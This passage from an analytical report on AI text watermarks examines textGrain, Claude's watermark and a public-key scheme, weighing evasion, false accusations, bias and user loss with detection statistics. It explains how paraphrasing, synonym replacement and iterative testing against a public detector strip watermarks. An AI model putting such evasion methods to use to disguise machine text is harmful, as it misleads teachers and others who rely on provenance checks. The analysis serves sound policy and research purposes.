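Besides the risk that cheats would use the detector to edit out the mark, another good reason for caution is that a positive result can be misread. Anthropic warns that its mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original.

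Milis and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Could LLM watermark detection be public?* in October 2026. As *TextSeal2* describes it, the company marks text with two keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can run a weaker test with the public key, while the company keeps the private key for a full check. A forger could use the public key to write text that passes the public test, but the company's full check would reveal the manipulation.

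This is a partial version of the publicly checkable watermark that Aaronson could not see how to build in 2023. TextSeal2's public test would need roughly twice as much text as the full test to reach the same certainty. Someone cheating could also run the public test on an essay and edit it until the test no longer detected the watermark. A trace might still be detectable with the private key, but a teacher with only the public key would not find it.

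## Were OpenAI's objections right?

OpenAI published no test results when it explained in 2024 why it was withholding its watermark. The figures it released with textGrain in October 2026 let readers check two of its objections: that people could easily get round a watermark, and that a detector would wrongly flag too many texts. The evidence on non-native English speakers comes mainly from research on classifiers. The best evidence on whether users would leave comes from the reaction to Claude's watermark in August 2026.

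### Circumvention

OpenAI tested textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). OpenAI said detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

Editing quickly weakened the watermark. In a test on 400-token texts, the detector found 92% of unedited watermarked texts. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut that to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to both 樊 and iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026), a report in a Polish technology magazine.

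The drop is steep because changing one word also spoils the calculations for the next few words, which depend on it. Suppose each calculation used three tokens and every word were a single token. Replacing 10% of the words at random would leave 73% of the calculations intact (0.9³), and replacing 25% would leave 42% (0.75³). If the signal shrank by the same proportion, detection would fall from 92% to about 65% in the first case and 23% in the second, which is close to what OpenAI measured.

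iMagazine concluded that ordinary proofreading completely neutralises the watermark. OpenAI's figures don't support that. Proofreading rarely changes as many as one word in ten, and even then the detector still found two-thirds of the texts. Replacing every fourth word is closer to rewriting.

These results are well below the 99.9% reported in 2024, which applied only to texts that were long enough. If textGrain's signal grows with length in the usual way, its result on 400-token psychology passages implies 99.9% detection at about 750 tokens. The length needed is probably greater, because some passages leave the model less choice than others and so carry a weaker signal. If every passage had carried an equally strong signal, doubling the length from 200 to 400 tokens would have raised detection from 80% to about 98%, but it rose only to 95%.

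Meta's tests of textGrain detected the watermark in 89% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but they used a different model and settings. A single detection rate is therefore of little use for judging a watermark unless the test conditions are also given.

Other research shows that the type of edit matters. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for models that send each token through only some of their parts. After a second model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector found 34.9% of those generated by one model and 57.0% of those generated by another. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had never carried the mark.

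*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three watermarks that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. It reports results as AUC, the chance that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | AUC, lowest to highest of the three marks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.993 to 0.999 |
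| Translation into French and back | 0.932 to 0.979 |
| One paraphrase | 0.873 to 0.897 |
| Three successive paraphrases | 0.796 to 0.872 |
| Summary, then expansion to full length | 0.597 to 0.887 |

These marks work differently from textGrain, so the numbers don't apply to ChatGPT. They also overstate how well detection would work in a classroom. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 finds only about one in five marked texts when limited to 1% false positives.

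Researchers have tried to make watermarks sturdier by tying them to meaning as well as to individual words. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) combined SynthID-Text with a meaning-based signal. This raised the average F1 score by 11.1% across four types of attack. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of marked texts found. Li, the textGrain report's first author, also named meaning-based marks as a direction for future work. But *CORE-BREW* (2026), which describes a watermark built to withstand moderate edits, acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most token-based marks, including its own.

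OpenAI was therefore right that people can get around a text watermark. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark too, but says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair reply when a person does the rewriting, but not when a second model does, because the text is still AI-generated.

The better reply is that many people don't bother to rewrite AI text. Li told 樊 that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged, and that it has little effect on carefully reworked text. The Next Web (2026) objected that Claude's watermark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate." But a student who breaks the rules by pasting in a whole essay is being careless rather than honest.

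How much a watermark helps depends on how many people edit the text, and there are no good figures for that. If half of the students who cheated pasted in 400 tokens unchanged and the other half replaced a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detector would find about 55% of their texts. That is too few for a school to rely on the watermark alone, but the detector can't find any while OpenAI keeps the watermark switched off. Ease of removal is therefore a weak reason not to use the watermark.

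### False accusations

The effect of a 1% false positive rate depends on how many texts carry the watermark. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and 2,000 of them contain OpenAI's watermark. The detector would wrongly flag 1% of the other 8,000, or 80 essays. How many of the 2,000 it correctly flags depends on how much the students edited them.

| Words replaced in the watermarked essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
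|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,840 | 80 | 4% |
| 10% | 1,320 | 80 | 6% |
| 25% | 340 | 80 | 19% |

Editing reduces the number of correct flags without adding wrong ones, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. The share also rises when fewer students use ChatGPT. If only 200 of the 10,000 essays carried the watermark and nobody had edited them, the detector would correctly flag 184 and wrongly flag 98, so about a third of the flags would be wrong.

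The risk grows with each essay checked. At this rate, a student who never uses ChatGPT and hands in 20 essays would have an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

OpenAI can reduce these errors by setting a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag eight of the 8,000 unmarked essays instead of 80. The usual bell-curve approximation suggests that it would still catch roughly 74% of the unedited watermarked essays, or about 1,480, so about one flag in 190 would be wrong. Mistral reports that its own watermark detects 91–95% of texts at the same 0.1% rate, so a detector can still be useful with a strict threshold.

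OpenAI's arithmetic about scale was correct, but the same objection applies to every test, and the company can choose the error rate. That choice is hard for outsiders to judge. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that no company with a text watermark in use has published how it calibrates its detector. A teacher needs to know the false positive rate to decide how much weight to give a positive result.

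Even a correct detection can lead to a false accusation, because a watermark does not show whether the model wrote a text or only reworked it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both warn. Li explained to 樊 that the detector measures only the statistical relation between the words and the key. It does not measure which ideas matter or who had them.

The amount of rewriting matters, however. 樊 writes that using an OpenAI model to polish just one or two sentences will leave a watermark. That is correct, but the detector would probably miss it, because the model makes few word choices in two sentences. Anthropic says the same about detecting proofreading, where nearly all the words remain the writer's own. The difficult cases are translation and heavy rewriting, where the model chooses most or all of the words.

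These cases could easily outnumber the detector's errors. Suppose a quarter of the 2,000 watermarked essays were students' own drafts that ChatGPT had translated or thoroughly reworded. The detector would correctly flag about 460 of them, nearly six times the 80 essays it flagged by mistake. A stricter threshold would not settle whether those students broke a rule, because that depends on what their university allows.

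EU law does not draw the line for them either, because, as a study for the European Commission (2026) points out, the AI Act does not define the assistive use that it exempts from marking. CREATe adds that companies may still mark exempt text if they choose. A positive result can therefore justify asking a student for drafts or an explanation, but it cannot justify a penalty by itself.

### Non-native English speakers

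Discussions of this objection often cite evidence about a different technology. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven AI-text classifiers on human-written essays. They used 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 from a Chinese education forum, written as practice for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

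The classifiers rarely made a mistake with the American essays but wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. All seven classifiers flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The cause was probably predictable wording. Many classifiers of the time treated text as artificial if a language model could easily guess each next word, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write that way. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%, even though the essays now contained more machine writing.

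The sample was small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as in language. Later work suggests that not all classifiers share the bias found in 2023. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang, Hao and colleagues trained classifiers on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and found little sign of bias against non-native speakers.

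Neither study is very relevant to watermarks, because text written without ChatGPT can match the secret key only by chance, whatever the writer's first language.

OpenAI's concern that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI as a language aid is plausible. Someone who drafts a report in Polish and has ChatGPT translate it would hand in watermarked text, because the model chose every English word, while a native speaker with the same ideas who put in the same effort might have no mark. Text that ChatGPT had only corrected for grammar would carry a much weaker signal, so the burden would fall mainly on the people who need the most help.

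There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI did not publish the research it cited in 2024. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company with a watermark in use reports its results by language or user group. A proper test would have to measure how much more often non-native speakers' work carries a watermark, and whether teachers or employers treat watermarked work worse than other work of the same quality.

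The complaints about Claude's watermark show that at least some users have this worry. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, feared that the mark would remain on original writing after Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations. He feared this could cause trouble in universities and jobs with strict rules on AI. *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes his concerns. One man's fear does not show that such harm is common, and much of it concerned light edits, which would often leave too little signal to detect.

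Withholding the watermark did not protect non-native speakers from suspicion either. Teachers who wanted to check for AI still had classifiers, which could wrongly flag people who had never used it. A watermark for ChatGPT alone would not have replaced classifiers, but it would have given students accused of using ChatGPT a test that does not depend on writing style. OpenAI identified a real risk of stigma, but it compared the watermark with no checking at all, when teachers were already using classifiers.

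### Loss of users

In OpenAI's 2023 survey, nearly 30% of users expected to use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Claude's watermark offered a chance to test that finding. Nemecek and colleagues call the response to it the largest real-world test so far of how the public reacts to AI watermarking. Within days, thousands of people joined the discussion online. A program that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

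The most common complaint was that a watermark would make Claude's code worse. Nemecek and colleagues could not test Claude, so they ran Google's public SynthID-Text software on two open-weight models. The watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. One model's share of correct answers on code fell by three percentage points, and the other showed no measurable loss. The detector did little better than chance on code from either model, so programmers had less reason to fear detection than many of them thought.

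Others suspected that the mark secretly identified them. Anthropic denies this, and the published method encodes no information about the user. But a company could give each customer a different key and then check which one matched a text. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test could rule this out. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's assurance that its detector does not identify users.

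Some users did leave. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* relays Business Insider's finding that dozens of users had posted on X about cancelling. Business Insider spoke to four of them, some of whom supplied confirmation. Villarroya gave up a plan that starts at $100 a month and moved to Cursor and Grok. Gizmodo adds that some users admitted they did not want their use of AI detected by clients or teachers who expected human work. Losing those customers costs the company money, but it is also a sign that the watermark was working as intended.

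Dozens of posts cannot show how common cancellation was. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. The company had an interest in saying so and gave no figures, but its statement covers all subscribers, while the posts came from people angry enough to write in public.

Other grievances make the watermark's effect harder to isolate. Fortune (2026) reported in April, four months before the watermark, that users were cancelling over the poor performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on dissatisfied customers, listed the watermark alongside usage limits, restrictions on outside agents and the lack of image generation.

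No public usage data isolate the effect of Anthropic's watermark. Anthropic introduced it worldwide, so no region without it was available for comparison. Cancellations are also an incomplete measure, since people can use a service less without cancelling it. OpenAI could use its own rollout as a better test by comparing how use changed in the EU and elsewhere, if it accounted for other differences between the regions.

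The available evidence suggests that a vocal minority objected and that any loss of users was too small for Anthropic to notice or admit. This reaction was milder than the survey had led OpenAI to expect. It does not prove that OpenAI could have released its watermark in 2023 without losing many users, because ChatGPT's users could then have switched to rivals with no watermark and no legal duty to add one.

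In the EU, the law has largely removed the option of switching to a service without a watermark for people who choose among the main commercial ones. Google, Anthropic and Mistral now have text watermarks there too. Each company can also tell customers that the law requires the watermark, as Anthropic did.

The competition argument still has some force because of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Companies add these watermarks in the software that picks each token, and someone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software. A regulator can require a company to mark the output of its service, but it has little power over what a private user runs at home. 凤凰网 reported that some of Claude's critics were considering Chinese models partly for this reason. Moving to an open-weight model takes more effort than opening another app, and most users have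 no strong reason to do it. Those who have one are often the people who most want their text to pass as human, so a watermarking rule for all companies protects OpenAI's business more than it helps teachers catch determined cheats.
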